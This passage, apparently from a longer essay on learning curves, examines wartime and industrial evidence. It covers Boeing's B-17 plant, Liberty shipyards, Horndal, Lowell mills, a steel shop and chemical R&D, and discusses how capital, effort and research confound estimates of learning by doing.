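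### How much the cutback can prove

During the first 31 months of Mishina's data, while production was expanding, monthly output had a correlation of 0.996 with record output and 0.966 with cumulative output. Record output and monthly output were practically the same variable until production fell, so his evidence for separating them comes almost entirely from the last nine months.

The plant was already converting to the B-29 during these months, and Mishina acknowledges that the confusion could have hidden any learning that continued. His capital figures for the period are also partly an assumption. He reduced them in equal steps from April 1944 to reach zero in May 1945, by which time the plant had stopped making B-17s.

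The timing of the lowest hours also fits poorly with his explanation. Output peaked in March 1944, but hours reached their minimum in August, when the plant was delivering only about 260 airframes a month. With capital per hour unchanged, his estimates imply that this drop in output should have raised hours by roughly 10%. The output record had not changed since March, yet hours still fell. Continued experience may explain this, or the reorganisation behind the March record may have taken a few months to have its full effect.

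The rise in hours after August also has more than one possible explanation. Mishina attributes it to lost economies of scale. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, finds strong evidence that a firm's experience fades, so unit cost can rise while cumulative output is still growing. When experienced people leave a plant or move to another airplane, the plant might well lose some of its know-how. Mishina considered this possibility but thought it would be hard to explain why a plant would lose know-how so quickly and so constantly.

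Forty monthly observations from one plant cannot settle the question, especially when each month closely resembles the one before. Lafond and colleagues report that the halt in progress during the cutback does not generalise to their much larger set of wartime products. Conditions at Boeing were also exceptional, because the government would buy everything the plant could make and labour was short. According to Ross Thomson, productivity there grew by about 7% a month overall, while 2% a year is more typical of short-run learning.

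### Chemical products and new factories

Comparing many products can help separate experience from economies of scale, because some products grow faster than others over the same years. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 37 chemical products and found a strong and consistent learning effect. This effect was more closely related to cumulative industry output and cumulative investment than to calendar time. Economies of scale were statistically significant but small compared with the learning effect.

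This is stronger evidence for the learning curve than any of the evidence from Seattle, because it holds up against both time and scale as alternative explanations. It is less clear what the chemical makers learned from. Cumulative investment measures how much plant the industry has installed, so its apparent effect could come from better equipment as easily as from experience. Lieberman also found that the slope of the curve varied with research spending and capital intensity, which suggests that output alone did not determine how quickly costs fell.

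Bahk and Gort (1992), in *Decomposing Learning by Doing in New Plants*, looked at equipment directly, using American census records from 1973 to 1986 on 1,281 new plants in 15 manufacturing industries. They regressed each plant's shipments on its number of employees, average wage (a proxy for workers' general skills), capital stock and cumulative output, as well as the calendar year. They also included the average vintage of the plant's equipment, meaning the typical year in which the plant invested in it.

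When Bahk and Gort left vintage out of their regression, output from the same inputs rose by 2.0% a year. When they added it, equipment that was one year newer was associated with 3.5% more output, and the yearly trend fell to −1.1%. They concluded that industry-wide progress reached plants through new machines. The split between the vintage effect and the yearly trend is uncertain because equipment usually gets newer as the years pass. Their sum, 2.4% a year, is more reliable than either estimate and is close to the original trend.

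A plant's own cumulative output still mattered a little after this correction. With vintage included and the time trend left out, doubling cumulative output went with 2.4% more output from the same inputs. When Bahk and Gort measured experience as cumulative output per worker, the figure rose to 5.6%. In a larger sample of 2,150 plants in 41 industries, the same measure of experience gave 5.7% with shipments as output and 2.7% with value added, which subtracts the cost of materials.

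The per-worker figures are probably too high. A plant that has always been efficient will have high output per worker in both the past and the present, even if it has learned nothing. Plant fixed effects would remove such permanent differences, but Bahk and Gort's regressions do not include them, and most of the variation in their data is between plants. But Bahk and Gort also define learning more narrowly than Wright did, excluding skills that workers are paid for in higher wages and knowledge that spreads through the industry. Their small estimates are therefore compatible with a larger total effect of experience.

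They also followed 237 plants for ten years to find out how long learning lasts. The contribution of capital to output grew until the fifth or sixth year, while the contribution of labour kept growing for at least ten. *A Note on Productive Learning* (2007) applied a similar approach to 1,000 British businesses and found that learning did most for labour when firms were very young, and most for physical capital as they grew older. Both studies found that businesses keep improving after they open, but their results differ on when labour and capital improve.

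### Do scale and new equipment come from experience?

Defenders of learning curves can reply that these corrections remove too much, because experience may enable a firm to run a larger plant or design a better machine. As the formula for omitted-variable bias showed, a simple regression estimates b + c × d, where b is the effect of cumulative output on cost at a given plant size, c is the effect of plant size on cost, and d is how much plant size rises with cumulative output. If making more units causes plants to grow, the whole sum is an effect of experience, and holding plant size constant leaves out c × d.

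Controlling for scale hides part of the effect of experience only if making more units would by itself have led to larger plants or better machines. At Boeing, production experience did not lead to the machines. The main wartime expansion began in May 1940, after a French order for another airplane and President Roosevelt's call for 50,000 airplanes a year, and the government financed much of it. Boeing had most of the equipment before it had made many of the production bombers. The argument is stronger for monthly output, because the plant could exceed its planned capacity only by finding better ways to work. Holding monthly output constant may therefore hide some of what Boeing learned, and the true effect of experience could be larger than the 18% per doubling that remains after the ordinary correction.

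There is some evidence from chemicals against the idea that experience in making a product allows firms to build larger plants. In *Market Growth, Economies of Scale, and Plant Size* (1987), Lieberman examined 22 products and found that new plants became larger over time, following a trend unrelated to market growth. If experience had made larger plants possible, plant size should have increased sooner in fast-growing markets, where experience accumulates faster. The trend instead suggests engineering progress that was available however fast a particular market grew.

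Newer equipment is harder to classify. A plant that opens with the latest machines benefits from them before it has any experience of its own. But the machine makers may have learned from earlier customers, in which case the industry's experience helped lower the new plant's costs. Bahk and Gort favour this interpretation and treat the gains from newer vintages as a form of industry-wide learning. However, research by the machine makers would produce the same result in Bahk and Gort's data, regardless of how many units the customers had made. In Seattle, most of the equipment was at least in place before output peaked, whereas America's wartime shipyards kept adding equipment as they built more ships.

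## How much did the Liberty shipbuilders learn?

Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels that the United States Maritime Commission ordered in huge numbers from 1941. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in about four years, including 119 tankers, coal carriers and transports. Economists came to regard the programme as one of the best examples of learning by doing. Investment records from the National Archives later showed that the yards had also been adding a lot of equipment, which accounts for a large part of the apparent learning.

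Steel plates entered a Liberty yard on the landward side, and welders joined them into large sections in a prefabrication area. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull, which stood on one of the yard's building berths, called ways. After the launch, workers painted, wired and rigged the ship at a nearby dock, and the yard usually laid another keel on the empty way within a day. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct construction labour.

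In *Learning and World War II Production Functions* (1965), Leonard Rapping reported that labour hours per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122%. He described this as about 40% a year, which is the total divided by three, but the compound rate is about 30% a year. Both rates are far above the 2.4% a year he gave for the whole American economy between 1909 and 1961.

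Individual yards improved even faster than the average, because new yards kept joining the programme with slow first ships. Thompson collected these figures for the four largest yards, in thousands of labour hours per ship:

| Yard | First Liberty ship | Record ship | Last Liberty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 1,735 | 406 | 475 |
| Richmond No. 2 (California) | 1,164 | 302 | 352 |
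| Bethlehem-Fairfield (Baltimore) | 1,199 | 412 | 465 |
| Oregon (Portland) | 1,058 | 294 | 530 |

At the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship), labour hours per ship fell by 73% from the first ship to the last. The Maritime Commission's cost per ship fell by only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million, so here too a learning curve based on labour hours is much steeper than one based on total cost.

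### Why economists trusted the case

To measure learning, a researcher would ideally observe several factories making the same product repeatedly while little else changes. The Liberty programme seemed to offer these conditions, with one standard design, many yards and good government records. Rapping also expected learning to be unusually easy to see because the yards had recruited workers who had never built a ship and successful managers who were also new to shipbuilding. In *Making a Miracle*, a lecture on countries that grow very fast, Lucas (1993) called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of that bears on on-the-job productivity change" and praised how clean the experiment was.

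The yards may well have learned a lot from building long runs of one product, but they were not typical of wartime industry. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that output per combined unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year across American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944.

The first estimates of the yards' learning came soon after the war. Searle (1945), in *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs*, found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output went with 12–24% fewer labour hours per ship. This was an ordinary learning curve, with no allowance for other causes. Rapping's analysis of 15 yards was more careful. He estimated a production function, an equation that relates a yard's output to everything that goes into producing it:

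output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here W is the number of ways in use, L is labour hours, Y is the yard's cumulative output, and λ is a time trend. The exponent γ is an output elasticity, the percentage rise in output associated with 1% more cumulative output when labour, ways and the date stay the same. It averaged 0.23 over Rapping's six regressions, so doubling a yard's cumulative output was associated with about 17% more output. The time trend had no significant effect, and including it did not weaken the effect of cumulative output.

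In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the Liberty shipyards again to test whether experience lasts. They also controlled for labour turnover, and Thompson notes that Rapping's main findings still held. So by 1990 the Liberty curve had held up after controls for labour, calendar time and turnover. Rapping had urged "extreme caution" in interpreting his regressions, but later writers rarely repeated the warning.

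### Annual and monthly data

Estimates of learning can also depend on whether researchers count output by the month or by the year, at least if the cumulative total includes the current period's output. Suppose that a yard learns nothing, has delivered 100 ships and normally delivers 10 a month. If a good supply of steel raises one month's output by 20%, to 12 ships, the cumulative total at the end of the month is 112 instead of 110, or less than 2% more. If it raises a whole year's output by 20%, from 120 ships to 144, the total at the end of the year is 244 instead of 220, or 11% more.

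In annual data, output and cumulative output rise together partly because the year's output is a large part of the cumulative total, and the regression counts some of this as learning. The problem is much smaller in monthly data. Researchers can avoid the overlap by using the total at the start of each period, as Rapping did, but with annual data a new yard would then appear to have no experience for its whole first year, while it built its first dozens of ships.

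Annual figures also hide the order of events. Calship delivered its standard Liberty ships between February 1942 and May 1944, so annual data would give only three observations. Two of its major expansions came in 1942, and no regression on three points could show whether hours fell before or after the new equipment arrived.

### Cranes and unfinished yards

Rapping, and later Argote and colleagues, had no figures for capital, so they used each yard's number of shipways as a proxy. This was reasonable because shipways limit how many ships a yard can build at once. But the number hardly changed over time at any one yard, so capital looked nearly constant in the regressions, and the coefficient on cumulative output could include gains that came from new equipment.

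Two yards with the same number of ways could have very different equipment. Thompson compared seven large yards and found that crane capacity, which limited the size of the sections a yard could assemble before lifting them, ranged from 22 to 46 tons per way. The four yards with above-average productivity averaged 41 tons per way, compared with 27 for the three with below-average productivity. The pattern is only rough, since Bethlehem-Fairfield had the most machinery per way of the seven but below-average productivity.

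More important for the learning curve, investment continued long after the yards opened. In the year to June 1944, the Maritime Commission spent $31 million on extra facilities at existing yards without adding any shipways, so a researcher who measured capital by counting shipways would have recorded no increase.

The yards also began laying keels before they were fully built. Work on the Calship site began in January 1941, and the first keel was laid in May. At the South Portland yard in Maine, only three of seven planned cranes were working in January 1942, more than three months after the first keel. The yard had four ships under construction, and workers were welding two of them largely by hand. Without cranes and prefabrication buildings, much of the work had to be done on the ways, where it took longer and needed more labour. As the buildings and cranes came into use, hours per ship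 would have fallen even without any learning.

Calship laid the keel of its twentieth ship on 14 January 1942 and finished the ship in 157 days. It laid the twenty-first keel two weeks later and finished that ship in 119 days, the largest drop between any two successive ships. Two weeks of extra practice cannot plausibly explain the drop, especially as the yard had not yet delivered its first ship. Thompson infers that the later ship had full access to the prefabrication facilities and that some of the earlier ones did not. He has no record of when each building opened, so the inference is circumstantial, but it fits what happened at the other yards.

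The effect on a fitted curve can be large, because the first few ships cover many doublings. Cumulative output doubles four times between the 1st ship and the 16th, and four more times between the 16th and the 256th. If a yard's first 16 ships were slow because it had no cranes, half of the curve's range up to the 256th ship would reflect delays from the missing cranes. Frederic Lane, the programme's official historian, left out each yard's first round of ships for this reason when he compared the yards' productivity.

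### What happened when capital went into the regression

Thompson's 2001 article, which has the same title as his 1997 working paper, used archival investment records for six yards. He estimated a production function much like Rapping's, with each yard's actual capital in place of its ways:

output = A × K^α × L^β × E^γ

Without capital data, the elasticity of output with respect to experience was 0.493, so a doubling of experience raised monthly output by 41%. With capital included, the elasticity fell to 0.291 and the gain from a doubling fell to 22%. The difference of 0.202 is omitted-variable bias, so about two fifths of the apparent learning effect came from capital deepening.

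The 0.291 is an output elasticity, so it should not go straight into the learning-curve formula as the cost exponent b. If a yard keeps the same workers and equipment and delivers 22% more ships, its labour hours per ship fall by 18%, because 1/1.22 is about 0.82. Without the capital data the same calculation gives 29%. The yard could instead deliver the same number of ships with fewer workers. Labour hours then fall with an exponent of γ/β, because cutting labour by 1% lowers output by β%. If β were 0.7, for example, doubling experience would save 25% of the labour. None of these figures includes what the yard spent on steel or cranes, so none is a learning rate for total cost. (The estimate for Boeing's B-17 plant that allows for scale and equipment also happens to be 0.291, but it is an exponent on labour hours.)

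Rapping's time trend failed to remove the effect of equipment, and Calship's figures suggest why. In Thompson's data for the yard, the logarithm of cumulative investment had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of cumulative output but only 0.72 with the date. Investment came in bursts, and a time trend can remove only the part of a confound that changes steadily with time, so most of the effect of capital was still attributed to cumulative output.

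The close link between capital and experience limits Thompson's result too. When he estimated Rapping's equation for Calship alone, the elasticity of output with respect to cumulative output was 0.30, and when he replaced cumulative output with cumulative investment, the elasticity was 0.34. Data from one yard could fit either explanation about equally well. Using six yards helps because they invested at different times, but capital and experience still moved together, so the split between them is less certain than a reader might infer from the figure of 0.291.

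Thompson's article also leaves out training, research and inventions from outside the yards. All of these probably improved as the programme went on, so the remaining 0.291 may include some of their effects. Errors in the capital figures may also have inflated it. The archives record when the Commission authorised spending, which was some time before the equipment came into use, so researchers have to guess the later date. Measuring capital inaccurately usually leads to underestimating its effect, and some of that effect can then be wrongly attributed to experience.

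### Did new orders or lessons lead to the investment?

The corrected estimate would be too low if building ships taught the yards what equipment they needed. Thompson argues that this did not happen on any large scale, because the major investments followed sudden increases in the government's demand for ships. The main events at Calship line up well:

| Date | New work for the yard | Investment approved |
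|---|---|---|
| Early 1941 | First contract, for 31 ships | $4.8 million for ways and supporting facilities |
| April 1941 | 24 more ships, after Congress funded a second batch for Britain | $4.3 million for more ways and facilities |
| January 1942 | 109 more ships, after the attack on Pearl Harbor | $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment |
| June 1942 | 60 more ships, after heavy losses to torpedoes in the Atlantic | $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment |
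| April 1943 | Conversion to the heavier Victory ship | $4.7 million for upgraded facilities |

Officials gave the same explanation at the time. The Maritime Commission's regional construction director wrote in June 1942 that Calship needed its latest expansion to deliver as many ships as the site physically allowed. Torpedo attacks and Pearl Harbor did not depend on how much Calship's managers had learned, so this is good evidence that the timing of the large investments did not depend on it either.

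It is weaker evidence about the rest. The investments in the table total $18.5 million, and the Commission approved another $8.2 million for Calship in other authorisations between May 1941 and January 1943. Thompson does not match those authorisations to particular orders. The $8.2 million is more than the two 1942 expansions combined, and spending of this kind might well follow from managers noticing a bottleneck.

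Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, who headed the programme, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Lane adds that Vickery often suggested the purchases himself, as he went from yard to yard telling each one what another was doing better. The yards were learning, but much of what they learned came from other yards, so a yard's own cumulative output would be a poor measure of it.

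The orders were not fully independent of experience either. Thompson notes that yards that had already built ships faster than average were more likely to win further contracts. If experience made Calship fast, and its speed won it the order for 109 ships and the equipment that came with it, then experience led to the investment, even though the total demand for ships came from the war.

The new orders also explain the timing of the funding better than how it was spent. Calship had laid about fifty keels by June 1942, when it chose cranes that could lift larger preassembled sections. The records of contracts and authorisations don't show whether its managers chose them because of what they had seen on those fifty hulls or whether engineers had known from the start that bigger cranes were better.

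Thompson's argument therefore works well for the basic expansion of the yards and less well for the smaller improvements. The estimate that controls for capital is still the better measure of how much a yard would gain from building more ships with the equipment it already has. It probably understates the gain for a yard that can spend money to apply what it learns.

### The stronger claim in the working paper

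Thompson's 1997 working paper drew a much stronger conclusion than the published article. It covered only Calship and concluded that the yard's growth left "no room for learning by doing". Unfinished facilities, investment, employment, capacity use and lower quality appeared to account for nearly all of the fall in labour hours, with about 5% left unexplained on average and 10% at most.

Two of the paper's choices made this result likely. Hours per ship fell by 45% over the first twenty ships, and Thompson attributed the whole drop to the unfinished yard. But Calship's workers had just begun making an unfamiliar product, which is when learning is usually fastest, so learning probably caused at least some of the drop.

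For the remaining ships, Thompson estimated in the working paper how labour hours varied with capital and employment, but left out experience. Because capital and experience had a correlation of 0.91, the estimated effect of capital could include most of the effect of learning. Rapping had the opposite problem, since he included experience but had only a poor measure of capital, and his estimate of the effect of experience could therefore include the effect of equipment.

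Thompson also used instrumental variables to try to correct errors in the capital figures. This method replaces measured capital with the part of it that other variables can predict, here the date and cumulative output. It is valid only if those variables affect labour hours through capital alone. For cumulative output, this means assuming that experience saves labour in no other way, but whether it does is the question Thompson set out to answer.

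The estimates are also suspiciously large. Thompson found that 1% more capital, with employment unchanged, lowered hours per ship by about 1.6%. That means a yard could triple its output by doubling its equipment, without hiring anyone. If it doubled its workforce as well, its output would quadruple. Some economies of scale are plausible in a shipyard, but returns that large suggest that the estimated effect of capital includes the effect of something else.

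The 2001 article included capital and experience in the same equation and still found a substantial effect of experience. Readers who cite Thompson as showing that the shipbuilders learned almost nothing are relying on the working paper. The published estimates support the more moderate view that earlier studies overstated learning considerably because they lacked data on the new equipment.

### Cracked hulls

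A learning curve also assumes that the last unit is the same product as the first. If workers save time by doing a job badly, labour hours fall and the curve becomes steeper, but the buyer discovers the defects later. Something like this happened with the Liberty ships.

In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, one day old, broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. Other new ships had already cracked. According to Thompson, 394 of the 2,699 Liberty ships (nearly 15%) had fractured by June 1946, 103 of them badly enough to sink or endanger the ship. He found that ships built faster were more likely to fracture.

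There were good reasons to expect a connection. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and inspectors found welders who filled joints with loose metal and covered it with a thin weld. A Baltimore court convicted one of them, a minor, of making defective war material. At Calship, some welders had handed in test plates made by other people. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated the safety inspections, also told yards and inspectors that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more to the country than the workmanship needed for full durability.

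Thompson estimated how strongly fractures were related to labour hours, using the 306 standard Liberty ships that Calship built, 63 of which fractured. He controlled for each ship's years of service, when its keel was laid, and design changes that the Maritime Commission imposed in the spring of 1943. For ships begun before those changes, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours per ship to 350,000 raised the predicted chance of a fracture from about zero to almost a third. The design changes reduced that chance to about a tenth for the ships built fastest.

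Careless work may explain the cracks, but so may automatic welding machines. Yards expanded their use in late 1942, and the machines saved labour but weakened some critical joints. If so, the new equipment partly caused both the drop in labour hours and the cracks. The regression cannot separate careless work from faulty machine welding, but in either case the later ships, which took fewer labour hours, were worse.

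Fractures affect measured productivity less than the stories suggest. In the working paper, Thompson converted them into labour hours. He assumed that a serious fracture required 150,000 hours of repairs and kept the ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one required 50,000 hours and one month. He valued the lost service as a share of the hours that the ship had taken to build. For a ship built in 400,000 hours, the average fracture adds just under 100,000 hours, given the mix of serious and lesser fractures at Calship. If the ship had a one-in-three chance of cracking, the expected addition is about 33,000 hours, which brings the effective total to 433,000. Calship's first ship took 1,735,000 hours, so most of the improvement remains.

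Thompson's published article corrects for quality, which reduces one measured productivity gain from 122% to 113%. The true loss from lower quality was somewhat greater, at least if the published correction resembles the working paper's, which counts repairs and lost service but omits cargo and the danger to crews. Even so, unmeasured quality decline was a minor confound here compared with capital. It could matter much more for a product where a hidden defect costs nearly as much as the product itself.

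### How quickly did the yards forget?

Cumulative output can only rise, so an ordinary learning curve assumes that a yard keeps everything it has ever learned. Argote and colleagues replaced it with a stock of experience that fades:

this month's experience = (1 − δ) × last month's experience + last month's output

Here δ (delta) is the share of experience that a yard loses each month. When δ is 0, the stock equals cumulative output. Argote and colleagues found that experience depreciated rapidly and that cumulative output greatly overstated how long learning lasted.

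According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes the complexity scholar César Hidalgo, their estimates were about 15–25% a month, and Thompson later reduced the figure to 3–6%. The difference is very large over a year without production:

| Loss per month | Time until half is gone | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 months | 3% |
| 15% | 4.3 months | 14% |
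| 6% | 11 months | 48% |
| 3% | 23 months | 69% |

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) found rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported" and added that they may well be zero. He used National Archives data that let him allow for changes in what each yard was building and try different forms of the learning curve. The essay's summary, that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, is right only for the top of his range.

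Changes in the mix of ships can easily look like forgetting. Calship built only standard Liberty ships until April 1943, then 30 tankers on the same basic design, and later the heavier and more complex Victory ships. Its hours per ship became unusually erratic in mid-1943, when it was building the tankers. In a regression that treats all these ships as the same product, hours per ship rise as cumulative output grows, and a high rate of forgetting will fit the rise quite well. The last Liberty ships may also give a false impression of forgetting. They took more hours than the record ship at all four of the largest yards, and the yards' conversion to other ships is a likely reason. The design changes of 1943 may also have added work.

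A high rate of forgetting also makes experience hard to tell apart from recent output. If a yard loses 20% of its experience each month and delivers 10 ships a month, its stock of experience levels off at 50 ships, because it then loses 10 ships' worth a month and gains 10. That stock equals only five months of production. If a steel shortage holds back output for half a year, low output in the earlier months will predict low output in the later ones, whether or not anyone has forgotten anything. Economies of scale could produce a similar pattern, since a yard that has recently been busy is usually still busy.

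Thompson's lower rates are more convincing because they allow for the mix of ships, the most obvious alternative explanation. But they come from yards that mostly kept producing, and only a few years passed between the first Liberty ship and the last. The data are therefore weak evidence of how much know-how a yard would keep after several idle years, by which time many of its managers and welders would have found other work.

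## Does cumulative output measure experience, or effort and research?

New equipment accounted for much of the apparent learning in the Liberty yards, so a factory that bought almost none should give a cleaner measure of experience. The Horndal ironworks in central Sweden seemed to be such a factory. It made no significant investments between 1935 and 1950, yet its output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported the case in 1961 and called it "pure productivity", according to an article from the University of Chicago's business school. Arrow made it famous the following year by attributing the gain to learning from experience. Economists now call productivity growth without much investment the Horndal effect.

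Over 15 years, growth of 2% a year compounds to about 35% more output per hour, or 26% fewer hours per ton. Turning that into a learning rate also requires knowing how much the works had made before 1935. If it made the same tonnage every year and its relevant experience began in 1920, cumulative output doubled once by 1950 and the learning rate is 26%. If that experience began in 1875 instead, cumulative output rose by only a quarter, and the same gain implies a learning rate of about 60%.

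A learning curve also predicts that productivity growth will slow if yearly output is constant. In the 15-year case, cumulative output grows by almost 7% in the first year and just over 3% in the last, so productivity growth should roughly halve. Chicago Booth describes the rise at Horndal as steady, which fits a time trend better than a learning curve unless the works' yearly output was growing.

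Other things were changing at Horndal too. The works replaced equipment that broke, and a replacement may well be better than the original. According to Hendel and Spiegel's *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* (2014), Mats Genberg's 1992 study of the works attributed its productivity growth to small alterations to the equipment, changes in organisation and greater effort by the workers.

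### The cotton mills of Lowell

David (1973), in *The Horndal effect in Lowell, 1834-1856*, documented similar growth in cotton textiles at Lowell, Massachusetts, and also credited experience. The mills' early workers were mostly literate daughters of New England farmers, and these women seldom stayed long. Irish immigrants with less schooling gradually replaced them and stayed longer. According to Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, David argued that the new workforce was more skilled because time on the job mattered more than schooling.

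But a mill's cumulative output can grow without its workers becoming more experienced. If weavers always stay for two years on average, the typical weaver has no more experience in the mill's twentieth year than in its fifth, although cumulative output may be four times as large. Cumulative output can then stand for experience only if what workers learn stays in the mill after they leave, for instance in its routines or machine settings. At Lowell, the workers' own experience did rise, but it rose because the mills changed whom they hired.

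Leunig used payroll records from 1903 to 1912 to measure how much a worker's own practice could raise output at another Massachusetts firm, Lyman Mills in Holyoke. Its ring spinners tended machines that twisted cotton into yarn, and the mill paid those in his sample by the amount they produced. Adjusted for changes in pay rates, their earnings rose from about 9 cents an hour to 12 over the first two years and then levelled off.

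Experienced spinners might have earned more only because the weaker ones had quit. To check, Leunig grouped the spinners by how long they eventually stayed and followed each group only over weeks in which none of its members left. Every group improved, and the spinners who stayed longest had not started out any better. So the spinners did learn, though part of their gain came from the extra machines the mill gave to experienced spinners. Replacing a workforce of beginners with fully trained spinners would raise output per hour by a third, about as much as Horndal gained, but a mill could do this only once.

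Another way to measure experience is to count the years an industry has been operating. David tried both years and output in a 1970 study of American cotton textiles, where the two had a correlation of 0.999. He chose years, partly because productivity measured that way rose by about 20% with each doubling of experience, which was closer to the rates found in other industries. Ishikawa (1973), in *Conceptualization of Learning by Doing*, objected that learning rates in other industries are not evidence about cotton. The objection is a good one, because with a correlation that high the cotton data could not show which measure was better, and the choice had to rest on outside assumptions.

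### Harder work

William Lazonick and Thomas Brush re-examined the Lowell case in 1985. According to Hendel and Spiegel, they concluded that productivity grew because of social factors and better relations between managers and workers. Leunig, however, says their article strengthens David's argument because it showed that workers' experience was an important determinant of productivity. Both summaries can be right, since a workforce can become more experienced while its relations with management also change. But citing the article as evidence that experience did not matter at Lowell would contradict Leunig's reading.

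Work intensity is a confound because labour hours measure how long people work, not how hard. If managers gradually get more effort out of each hour, output per hour rises along with cumulative output, and a regression without a measure of effort attributes the increase to learning. Good measures of effort are rare, and even a change that managers wrote down can be hard to classify.

*Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) describes one such change. In 1842 the Lowell firms began assigning three looms to each weaver instead of two. Suppose a mill with 60 looms cuts its weavers from 30 to 20, and each loom then makes 10% less cloth because its weaver has more to watch. Output per weaver rises by 35%, as much as Horndal gained in 15 years. The gain could come from harder work, since each weaver has more to do every minute. It is also capital deepening, because each weaver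 has more equipment even though the mill has bought none. If weavers can manage a third loom only after long practice, it is learning as well.

A lack of new investment therefore does not keep capital per worker constant. Leunig notes that Pamela Nickless found rising capital per worker in the New England mills and questioned the emphasis on skill for that reason. Bessen answers that experience made the extra looms possible. Assigning three looms to a weaver had been unprofitable before 1842. After that, the firms increasingly hired local residents, who stayed longer than the literate farm girls, although those who could not read learned more slowly. Bessen's later study of nineteenth-century weaving, *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), attributes much of the bias towards saving labour to weavers' new knowledge and skills, and finds that wages and prices influenced how much they acquired.

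Bessen's account is a good defence of the claim that weavers learned at Lowell, but it gives little support for measuring that learning by cumulative output. He argues that the mills got skilled weavers when it was profitable to keep people long enough to train them. More cloth from weavers who soon left would have added to cumulative output without producing many weavers who could run three looms.

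The distinction between effort and skill also matters for cost. Workers often want more pay for a faster pace, so labour costs fall by less than hours do. There is also a limit to how hard people can work, and they may slow down again when managers can no longer insist on the faster pace.

### A steel mill with dated changes

Hendel and Spiegel had much better records than historians have for Horndal or Lowell. They studied a shop that melts scrap in an electric furnace and casts it into steel bars called billets. It kept the same furnace throughout, ran day and night, and lost almost no workers. Average daily output still rose 91%, from 321 tons in 1997 to 613 in 2008. The shop spent 22.5% more of its time running, melted 37% more batches per day of operation, and got 13.9% more steel from each batch.

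The shop had to close for major upgrades, so Hendel and Spiegel could look for jumps in output after each closure. They could also look for a jump after June 2001, when a bonus scheme began paying all three shifts if the day's output per hour passed a threshold. Managers wanted workers to "run rather than walk" and expected them to push out weak colleagues. Bonuses grew from about 35% of base pay to about 60%. Hendel and Spiegel estimate that investment explains 15% of the rise in output and the bonuses 18%, which leaves two thirds unexplained.

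The 18% figure for the bonuses is less certain than it looks. Introducing the scheme had no significant effect, so the whole figure comes from revisions to it in March 2003 and July 2005, each a few months after a new transformer was installed. If workers needed those months to make full use of the new transformer, some of the apparent effect of harder work was due to the equipment.

Hendel and Spiegel also tested whether cumulative output explains the rest. They regressed monthly output on cumulative output up to the previous month, a time trend and the dated changes, and found no significant effect of cumulative output. They take this as evidence against ordinary learning by doing. But the estimated elasticity was 0.23, the same as Rapping's average for the shipyards, and its standard error was about 0.49. Within two standard errors of the estimate, the effect of doubling experience could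 be anything from a 40% cut in output to more than a doubling. The time trend was not significant either, although output plainly rose over the period. Collinearity would produce this pattern, so the test provides very little evidence for or against learning.

The managers attributed the growth to trial and error. A thicker heat-resistant lining lets the furnace melt more batches before the shop has to stop and replace it, but leaves less room for scrap in each batch. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but wears out the lining. The best balance differs between shops, even those with identical equipment, so workers have to find it by running the furnace. This explanation is plausible, though Hendel and Spiegel have only interviews and the smoothness of the growth to support it. If it is right, experience depends on how many variations the workers have tried, which a count of tons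 does not record.

### Research on 221 chemicals

The steel shop did no research and development, but many manufacturers do. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) examined how research and development affects a learning curve. They estimated ordinary curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, then used its detailed cost and research records and information from its staff to find out why some products' costs had fallen faster than others'.

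Unit cost was most strongly related to production experience for products that the company had targeted with specific initiatives, particularly process research, which looks for cheaper ways to make an existing product. Sinclair and colleagues found that problems on the plant floor generally had not prompted this research or supplied the ideas for it, so the research was not usually a kind of learning from production. Cumulative output mattered because it was related to expected future output, which determined how much a cheaper process would be worth.

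Suppose a company has made 500 tonnes of chemical A and 100 tonnes of chemical B, and expects to make the same amounts again. A research project on either one would cost $50,000 and save $200 a tonne. That would save $100,000 on A but only $20,000 on B, so the company funds only the project on A. A plot of the fall in cost against cumulative output would then show a larger fall for the product with the higher output, even if nobody learned anything by making it.

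A small model shows that this can produce a whole learning curve. Let R be the amount the company spends on process research for a product, and suppose that

unit cost = k × R^(−0.25)

where k is a constant. If the company expects to make Q units, it chooses R to minimise its total spending on research and production:

R + k × R^(−0.25) × Q

Research spending is best set where one more dollar of research saves one dollar of production cost. R is then proportional to Q^0.8, so unit cost is proportional to Q^(−0.2). If expected output is proportional to cumulative output, a regression that omits research will give a learning exponent of 0.2 and a learning rate of 13%. The omitted-variable formula gives the same result, with a true b of zero, a c of 0.25 for the effect of research on cost, and a d of 0.8 for how research scales with output.

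Here, demand can lower cost only if the company expects that demand, whereas in Clancy's imaginary solar industry no amount of buying could affect cost. If the company fills a rush order for 400 tonnes of B and expects no repeat, B's cumulative output catches up with A's, but research on B would still save only $20,000. If a customer signs a contract for 500 tonnes of B over the next five years, the research pays for itself, and the company can lower B's cost before making any of the 500 tonnes. A subsidy that guarantees future purchases could therefore lower cost by making research worthwhile, even where experience has no effect.

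As Ishikawa points out, Jacob Schmookler had already described the same incentive in his work on railways. Schmookler attributed the link between production and invention to the profits that inventors expected from a larger market.

### How far do these cases generalise?

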